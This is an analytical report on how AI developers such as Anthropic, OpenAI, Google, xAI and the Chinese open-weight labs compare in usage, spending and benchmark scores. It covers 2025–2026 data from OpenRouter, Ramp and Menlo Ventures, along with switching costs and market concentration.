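Even a correct task label does not establish the user's occupation. In OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which covers more than 800,000 messages from American users, 43.5% of messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A developer whose model writes a lot of code may therefore have fewer professional programmers among its customers than one would expect from its usage by task.

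### Each developer's work on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is useful for comparing developers because the same classifier labels requests to all of their models. The table shows what people used each developer's models for in 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

| Developer | Main uses, as shares of the developer's own tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% together |
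| OpenAI | Programming 29%, technology 29%; science fell from over half to under 15% during the year |
| Google | Spread across translation, science, technology and general knowledge; programming about 18% |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80% until late November |
| DeepSeek | Role-play and casual chat, often over two thirds |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Programming, 40–60% |

These percentages are shares of each developer's own tokens, so they do not show which developer supplied the most tokens for a task. A large developer's 18% can be more tokens than a small developer's 50%. Aubakirova and colleagues also give shares of spending on programming. Anthropic received more than 60% for most of the period and first dropped below that in the week of 17 November 2025. Google held about 15%, and OpenAI rose from about 2% in July to 8%. These shares leave out xAI, whose model had substantial use but was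 free at the time, so Anthropic's lead in the amount of code written was smaller than they imply.

Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November, though the early figure is uncertain because consistent labelling began only in May. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so programming probably made up only 20–25% of requests when it accounted for half of the tokens.

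Aubakirova and colleagues also found that, across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, which they take to mean that demand does not depend much on price. But they did not control for quality, and this hides part of the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues controlled for capability and got a figure about ten times as large.

Users spent roughly 20 times as much on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the two look like close competitors by token count. Claude processed about 1.5 times as many tokens, and its users paid an average of $1.96 per million, about 13 times the $0.15 that Gemini's users paid.

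### Who stays with a model

Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and counted how many were still active in later months. About 40% of the people who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. People who started using either model later left much faster. GPT-4o mini kept many of its first users, from July 2024, but few of those who came afterwards. No monthly group stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

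Their explanation is that customers try each new model on problems that earlier ones could not solve. If it is the first to solve one, the customer builds a system around it and has little reason to switch. If that is right, loyal early users are evidence of a real advance in capability, which investors could spot within a few months.

Early users may also stay longer because they are more committed customers than those who arrive later, whatever the model can do. Someone who moves 95% of their work elsewhere and sends an occasional request still counts as active. That is how 40% of users can remain after five months even though Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version typically loses half of its revenue share in about twelve weeks. Because retention is measured by model rather than by developer, a user who moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as a loss, although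 Anthropic kept the customer.

### What the laboratories publish

Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, while 4.2% were about programming. They compared this with an earlier study of Claude, in which programming accounted for 33% of work-related conversations.

The two percentages are shares of different things, so they don't show that Claude was eight times as popular for programming. The ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, 73% of which were unrelated to work by June 2025. Among work-related messages, all technical help, including mathematics and data analysis, fell from 18% to just over 10% in the year to July 2025. Measured that way, Claude's share was at least two or three times ChatGPT's.

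Even the corrected comparison covers only part of OpenAI's business. The sample left out company accounts, people who opted out of sharing data, and anyone not logged in. It also left out programming through the API or Codex, and Chatterji and colleagues suspect that growth in such programming is why technical help shrank within ChatGPT.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with ChatGPT over 28 days ending in June. All six researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the text those accounts generated, measured in output tokens. In company accounts, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the text. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) covers personal accounts from April to June. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce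 something, such as an edited text or an analysis, at work as outside it. Outside work, they still mostly asked questions.

The newest edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, samples Claude use continuously and uses a classifier to label what each conversation produced. In Claude's chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the most common results were explanations (17%) and documents or reports (15%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

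Anthropic also matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks, and found that better-paid tasks used more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Customer counts don't show this kind of link between use and value, but the link is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used a twentieth as many tokens.

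The product people use also affects the results. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one instruction in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If OpenAI's customers mostly write in ChatGPT and Anthropic's mostly in Claude Code, the two companies' usage records would differ even if their models were equally good.

Events unrelated to the model can also change the mix of tasks. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations in the March edition, partly because the sample was taken during school holidays. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as casual users signed up, many of them after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements.

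The index also covers only API requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it probably misses sales through cloud marketplaces, which supply nearly half of the company's revenue.

Laboratories can also measure quality from usage. In its January edition, Anthropic estimated how often Claude succeeded and found that the rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does on benchmarks. But no laboratory publishes such figures for its rivals. To compare two developers fairly, someone would have to label the same weeks of use with the same classifier and include all of each company's products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold the data and that their studies often address the laboratories' own questions. It describes a trial in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude, though Anthropic collected the data.

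### Which departments pay

In November, Ramp began publishing AI spending by department, which shows who uses AI without the need to read conversations. Kharazian reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of classified spending in October, although their spending was below its summer peak. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

A fall in other spending can't explain much of the rise in support's share, because other spending would have had to fall by about 95% if support spending had stayed flat. Support spending grew about 19-fold in four months relative to everything else. But because 1% of Ramp's businesses supply 80% of the revenue, a few large companies that put chatbots on their help desks could account for most of that growth.

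Spending by department is also an imperfect measure of spending by task. Engineers who build a customer chatbot may charge it to the engineering budget, in which case support work would account for more than 13.3% of spending. Ramp's department figures combine all AI developers, so they show which departments spend the money but not which developers receive it.

These figures still help to interpret the others. A developer that leads in programming leads in the work businesses currently spend most on, but is vulnerable if that spending stalls. Kharazian expects support work to go to cheaper, faster models rather than to the most capable ones. So far, though, the expensive models' share of spending has risen, from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

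### Agents that keep office hours

Two investigations published in November seem to contradict each other. Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, reports that agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. That is 130.9 trillion tokens a week, about seven times as many as people generate. Since agents overtook people in February, agent traffic has grown 37-fold and human traffic fivefold.

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) examines when Ramp's customers use tokens. If agents worked around the clock, each day would account for about a seventh (14.3%) of the week's tokens. Sunday accounted for 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

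Both can be right, because an agent can send nearly all the tokens in a job that a person started. At each step an agent normally reads the whole job so far again. If it starts with P tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds d tokens, then over n steps it reads

tokens read = n × P + d × n(n − 1) / 2

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 1,000 at each step and rereads the whole context each time processes 390,000 tokens over 20 steps. A programmer can start all of this by typing one sentence at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday and then going to a meeting. Menlo would attribute the tokens to an agent, while Ramp would count them as Tuesday usage.

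*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly because agents read so much text.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Human attention had become the limit, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

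Some of the tokens in Ramp's data could still come from autonomous agents. If only 4% of supervised AI use fell on Sundays, agents that run evenly all week could account for about 22% of tokens, and Sunday's share of the total would still be 6.3%. Some autonomous agents would run unevenly. An unsupervised customer-service chatbot is busiest when customers write, which for many businesses is on weekdays. The two companies' customers also differ, since Ramp's are American businesses and more than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from outside the United States.

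Token counts therefore overstate reach, the number of people or businesses that use a developer's models. Suppose that in one week, developer X's 1,000 users each ask 50 questions at 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 50 million tokens. Developer Y's 20 programmers each give an agent ten of the jobs described above, which use 78 million tokens in total. Y then has 61% of the two developers' combined tokens but 2% of their combined users.

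Token counts also overstate revenue. Mboizi (2026) points out in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* that much of what agents read is cached input, which is text the developer has kept from an earlier step and charges less to process again. If 85% of an agent's tokens are cached and cost a tenth of the usual price, a million tokens bring in the same revenue as 235,000 tokens at full price.

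A high token count also doesn't show that an agent is good. An agent that needs 40 steps for the job above reads 1.18 million tokens, three times as many as one that needs 20. If the two agents' developers had the same number of customers, the worse agent would have the larger usage share.

### Easy work and hard work

A developer can lead in one valuable kind of work and be almost absent from others. On OpenRouter in 2025, Anthropic received most of the money spent on programming, while role-play made up a very small share of its use. By contrast, more than half of the tokens for open-weight models went to role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this partly to open models' looser content filters. Choosing a model because it will write scenes that others refuse doesn't mean the user thinks it is more capable.

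Simple work also moves to cheaper models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that software developers are replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks, and that the volume going to Chinese models rose sevenfold from March to August. That rise is weak evidence that the Chinese models improved much in that time, though they may have.

Buyers can tolerate many more mistakes in some jobs than in others. Suppose a strong model sorts an email for 2 cents, a cheap one does it for 0.2 cents, and each mistake costs the company 5 cents. The cheap model saves 1.8 cents per email, so it is the better buy as long as it makes mistakes on fewer than 36 more emails in every hundred. Now suppose the strong model repairs a bug for $8, the cheap one tries for $1, and each failure wastes $100 of a programmer's time. The cheap model is then worth using only if it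 fails on fewer than seven more bugs in every hundred. A company that keeps using the cheap model to repair bugs must therefore have found it nearly as good as the strong one at that job, whereas using it to sort email shows only that it is good enough for sorting email.

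## When scores and market share disagree

Since late 2024, benchmark scores and market shares have often put different developers first. Both are dated, so readers can check which moved earlier when a developer's position changed. The longest record of market shares comes from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. Willison (2024) quotes its November 2024 edition, and National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports the mid-2025 edition. The newest edition uses a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers that Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

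| Menlo's estimates for business customers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | – |
| November 2024 | 24% | 34% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

Only the last two rows are clearly shares of API spending. Menlo described the older figures as market share or usage, so the overall trend is more reliable than a comparison between any two rows. Ramp's payment records roughly agree with the latest row. Anthropic received 60.5% of what businesses on Ramp spent on tokens in the week ending 23 October, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

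### OpenAI's lost ground

OpenAI entered the business market with a lead among consumers. Most people first used AI through ChatGPT, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* describes how that influenced what their employers bought. In April 2025, about 32% of Ramp's business customers paid OpenAI and under 8% paid Anthropic.

By then, OpenAI had already lost much of its lead in Menlo's series. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the loss, in June 2024, and heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that Menlo dates Anthropic's rise to that release. Menlo wrote that November that some businesses had moved from GPT-4 when the new Claude became the best model available. Anyone following the benchmarks could have seen the threat about five months before Menlo published the change in share.

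Ramp's customer count was the slowest measure to change. Menlo put Anthropic ahead by mid-2025, but OpenAI had more customers on Ramp until April 2026, when Ramp Economics Lab's *Anthropic beats OpenAI* reported 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. The delay would make sense if a few heavy users moved to Anthropic first. But Menlo and Ramp cover different businesses, so nine months is only a rough estimate of the delay.

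OpenAI then recovered some ground. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that GPT-5.5 had quickly joined the top models on key benchmarks and that OpenAI's Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code. By August, OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026). In September, OpenAI's share rose by 1.12 points and Anthropic's by 0.25.

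The spring gains in customers followed both better scores and free offers, and the customer counts cannot separate their effects. In May, Ramp asked in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) whether GPT-5.5 and "Codex freebies" would turn the tide for OpenAI. The size of the gains is also uncertain. Kitson's figures for May, 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI, are both almost seven points above Ramp's for April. Two jumps that large in a month do not look like ordinary growth, so Ramp may have revised its data in between.

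The recovery did not last long. In October Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points while OpenAI's stayed flat. On 9 December *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that Ramp's businesses spent 6.2% less on OpenAI in November than in October, and 5.5% more on Anthropic. Anthropic's sales to these businesses therefore grew by about 12% relative to OpenAI's in a month when the two companies' best models were roughly level on Epoch's index. OpenAI's price cut may explain part of its fall, but Anthropic had cut its prices too.

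### Google's high scores

By September 2026, Google's share of enterprise API spending had fallen from 21% to 9%, even though Google had seemed to be in the strongest position of any AI developer in December 2025. Axios had reported that Google's new image and text models were beating many rivals, and that OpenAI had declared an internal "code red" in response. Google also had its own chips, a large cloud business and billions of users.

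Gemini's scores did predict its gains among consumers. Axios' spring article says that Alphabet, Google's parent company, took consumers from OpenAI after the Gemini models pulled ahead. Business spending on APIs went to other developers, largely because so much of it pays for programming. In January, Wang and colleagues found that large companies used Gemini for a wide range of work, with coding the one notable exception. OpenRouter's records for 2025 had already shown that Google received far less of the money spent on programming there than Anthropic did. Usage by task therefore gave a better warning of Google's fall than its scores or its total share, which was still rising slightly in late 2025.

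Google's API sales probably grew even as its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in a year. If API spending rose as fast, Google's API sales rose about 2.3-fold.

Google also does well where existing customer relationships matter. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports that Gemini's growth came from accounts Google already had. In an August VentureBeat survey of 162 organisations, 33% named OpenAI's platform as their main one for building agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Anthropic had six times Google's share of API spending, but fewer than half as many organisations used its platform as their main one.

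### What predicted Anthropic's rise

The general rankings did not predict Anthropic's market share gain in 2025. Google and then OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index that spring, but between the middle and the end of the year Anthropic gained eight points in Menlo's series, while OpenAI gained two and Google one.

Coding ability was a better guide, though not every coding test would have helped. Programmers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it did worse on the coding benchmark that Fradkin used. Executives do credit the models. Those whom Wang and colleagues surveyed cited rapid gains in capability since the second half of 2024 as the reason for Anthropic's lead in software development and data analysis. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in that survey had its newest models in production, compared with 46% of OpenAI's. (The comparison is a little unfair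 to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 had been out for less time.)

The figures for September 2026, when Morning Consult ran Menlo's survey, allow a rough test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 cost the same per token that month. Astra led on Epoch's overall index by 166 to 164, and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Zhang and colleagues estimated a capability coefficient of 2.05 per standard deviation of the Epoch index, which is about 12 points. The predicted ratio of Anthropic's sales to OpenAI's is then

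from the overall index: e^(2.05 × −2/12) = 0.71

from software engineering: e^(2.05 × 3/12) = 1.67

Menlo estimates the actual ratio at 55/31, or 1.77. The ratio predicted from the software engineering score is close to this, but the method is too rough for the close match to mean much. The coefficient comes from comparing each developer's own models with one another, Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, and Anthropic's 55% includes its cheaper models. Still, the two scores favor different companies, and the coding score favors the one that sold more.

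Anthropic's share prospectus also shows how much the company depends on programming. According to SaaStr, business users of Claude who did not use Claude Code cost their employers under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost roughly 20 times as much.

A forecaster who ignored benchmarks and assumed that Anthropic would keep gaining market share would have been right about the direction in every edition of Menlo's series since November 2024. Extrapolating from past market share would not have worked in June 2024, when the trend still favoured OpenAI and the only sign of a change was a better model.

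### SpaceXAI's jump

SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% in September 2026 to 6.3% in October, a gain of roughly 1,900 companies. Kharazian attributes the growth to the company's coding product, its popular consumer agent Grokbot, and its large supply of computing power, and expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both scores and usage had shown early signs of strength. In March the company's best model was second on Arena, eight rating points behind Anthropic's. In the week of 1 December 2025 Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12%, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). But neither measure showed when businesses would start paying. The jump on Ramp came seven months after the Arena rating and ten months after the token count.

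It is also too early to tell how much the jump is worth, because some of the new customers may have signed up only to try the agent.

### Heavy use, little money

The gap between scores, use and money is widest for the makers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Alibaba is best known for its open-weight Qwen models. In mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max as tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. In Menlo's survey that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 95% of American businesses' API spending, open models received 4%, and everyone else received 1%. Qwen had 3% of the spending on open models. So despite the tie, Alibaba received at most about 1.1% of API spending, whether or not Menlo counts Qwen3.8 Max as open.

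Chinese developers received 89% of the spending on open models, according to 岳. Moonshot AI's Kimi models had 61%, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, had 7%. Moonshot's 61% amounts to only about 2.4% of all API spending.

Price almost exactly explains why open models have 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. If open models handle 19 million of every 100 million tokens, those tokens cost $2.47 and the other 81 million cost about $56.70, so open models get 4.2% of spending. The average price of an open model fell by about two thirds in a year, so open models' share of spending fell from 6% to 4% while their share of usage rose from 11% to 19%.

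Different sources give very different figures for open models, depending on whose customers they cover.

| Source | Date | Open models' share of use | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73–78% of tokens | just over a quarter |
| Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 29% of tokens | under 4% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% of tokens | 4% |
| Ramp (Kharazian) | November 2026 | – | 1% |

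OpenRouter's customers can change models most easily, and they have moved furthest toward open models. Open models handled 31% of tokens there in the week of 1 December 2025. The investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% in June 2026, before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and reached the top of a leaderboard for building web pages. OpenRouter says that open models became good enough for agents during the year, and agents reread so much text that small differences in price add up. On this marketplace, better models led to more use, as the scores would suggest, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money.

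Even the small sums in these figures overstate what the developers earn, because anyone may host an open-weight model. When an American company pays an American host to run Kimi, Moonshot may receive nothing. But Ramp's 1% understates adoption, because it leaves out companies that run a model on their own computers. Download counts would not fill that gap, since a bank that downloads a model once and uses it all year adds one to the count, while a test program that downloads the same file every night adds 365.

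### Bundles and defaults

One reason buyers can diverge from the scores is that they often never compare models. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) breaks down Menlo's survey of where businesses' additional AI spending came from. New budgets supplied 55% of the money and existing software budgets 22%. Of those 22 percentage points, 13 went to established software companies that converted their customers' existing licences into AI products. The other 9 points, or $12.6 billion, went to companies built around AI, so the 13 points are worth about $18 billion.

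The established suppliers do best in departments that already run on their software. ServiceNow received 91% of AI spending in IT departments, and Workday received 68% in human resources. A model developer gets part of that money only if one of these companies uses its model.

People who use a default product often don't find out whether they would prefer a rival. Wang and colleagues found in January that GitHub Copilot was still the most widely used coding tool in large companies. An earlier survey by the group asked software developers how likely they were to recommend Microsoft's Copilot, and the score fell by 48 points after the same developers tried Cursor, a rival tool. Sales of a default product are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a rival that its users have never tried.

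Bundling can't explain everything, because 78% of the new money came from outside software budgets. Microsoft, which has the strongest distribution, also includes Claude in Copilot, so a strong model can reach buyers through another company's bundle.

### Price, security and law

Some buyers know which model is best and choose another. According to Kitson, Kharazian thinks Anthropic's Fable struggled in the summer because of its price and strict terms on data storage. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. A hospital whose rules forbid outside companies from storing patient records can't buy such a model, however well it scores.

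When Menlo asked businesses in 2024 why they had changed models, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% a wider range of capabilities. The differences are small, but a ranking by test scores covers only performance and capabilities.

Buyers' views on security can change in a year or two. TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reported that Western businesses were wary of Chinese models and that Llama led among open ones. By September 2026, nearly nine tenths of American businesses' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Either businesses had become less wary or low prices had outweighed their concerns, though open models' 4% share of total spending suggests that many companies still stayed away. Large companies have also come to trust closed developers more. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of them were comfortable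 using a model directly from its developer, compared with about 40% in March 2024.

Low prices alone do not win much business. Aubakirova and colleagues cite Qwen 2 7B, which had few users even though it cost about five cents per million tokens. In Kharazian's December figures, businesses that had just started spending on AI spent 25.2% of that money on expensive models, and by their twenty-first month they spent 64% on them. This could be because businesses learn what the better models are worth, or because the businesses that needed expensive models were the ones that kept spending.

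Cheap rivals can hurt a leader even if they take few of its customers. Kharazian compares open models to low-cost airlines, which hold down the big carriers' fares far more than their share of passengers would suggest. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 partly because it sold the same work for less. A typical task costs about 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, and SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million. A developer that cuts prices can therefore lose share of spending while its customers use its models more.

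### The cost of leaving

Estimates of how often businesses change developers vary. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 11% of teams had switched developers in the past year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same developer, and 23% had changed nothing. In May 2026, Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, and that 52% of businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. These figures measure different things, since a team can keep its main model while its company cancels a subscription elsewhere. A fast-growing developer will also have an unusually large share of new customers.

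Market shares can change a great deal even if no customers leave. Menlo estimated that businesses' annual spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If Menlo's market shares are shares of that spending, OpenAI's sales grew by about three quarters, from $1.19 billion to $2.10 billion, while its share fell from 34% to 25%. Anthropic's sales grew from $0.84 billion to $2.69 billion, so it received 38% of the new spending and OpenAI received 19%.

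Whether switching models saves money depends on how much the customer spends. Zhang and colleagues explain that a buyer has to test a new model on its own work and adapt its software before saving any money. Suppose this takes $30,000 of engineers' time and the new model cuts the bill by a fifth. A company that spends $100,000 a month would recover the $30,000 in six weeks, while one that spends $500 a month would need 25 years. This is one reason spending, which comes mostly from heavy users, can shift months before customer counts do.

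Wang and colleagues think that switching costs are rising, and point out that many companies still use OpenAI's older models because those "work well enough". Yet 81% of the companies in their survey used or tested models from at least three developers, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Business leaders also told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments so they could change developers. A company with several suppliers can move work between them and avoid much of the trouble of finding and approving a new one.

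### Does a high share mean a strong position?

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Menlo's shares for September 2026 give

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of the market would add at most 25 points, if one company had all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated, which here is about 2.5.

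Under the 2023 *Merger Guidelines* of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version. Menlo's figures are far above both. The market has also become more concentrated quickly, with the same sum rising from about 2,130 in mid-2025 to 2,770 in late 2025, leaving out the smallest companies.

The threshold applies to mergers, not to companies that grow by selling more. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, so if OpenAI bought Google's API business it would rise by 2 × 31 × 9 = 558 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. Officials would also have to define the market, and the shares would be different if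 they included chatbots and finished applications, or customers outside the United States.

A high concentration index is weaker evidence of lasting market power when shares change quickly. OpenAI's 50% share in 2023 would have contributed 2,500 points by itself, but that share had halved by mid-2025. Open models show this even more clearly. The shares 岳 reports give an index of about 4,100 for open models alone, nearly the same as for the whole API market. But on OpenRouter, according to Tunguz, DeepSeek's early lead gave way to MiniMax and Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026, and launches from Alibaba and Tencent followed. When Anthropic first passed OpenAI on Ramp, Ramp Economics Lab warned against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader, because the pace of development "overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness".

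There is also evidence that commercial gains last longer than the capability leads that produced them. Zhang and colleagues found that after a release put a developer ahead of the other leaders, its capability lead shrank over the following year. The extra revenue it had gained showed no measurable decline, because the developer's later versions retained it. The data cover OpenRouter's customers, who can switch developers more easily than most.

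Courts have treated high shares in fast-moving markets differently depending on whether customers could easily switch. In 2013 the EU's General Court upheld the approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype, although the two companies together had 80–90% of one narrow segment of video calling. The court reasoned that large shares may not last in a young industry with short innovation cycles. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had a monopoly with Windows, which held more than 95% of its market. So many programs ran only on Windows that customers could not easily switch to a rival.

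Model APIs are closer to Skype, since half of the businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI on Ramp already pay both. Ramp Economics Lab calls the switching costs between Claude Code and Codex minimal. Platforms for building agents could become more like Windows, because a company that builds its agents with one developer's tools has to rebuild them to leave. OpenAI is stronger in agent platforms. Marshall reports that 52 of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. If companies end up tied to the platform they build on, OpenAI's 31% of API spending may be harder to take away than Anthropic's 55%.
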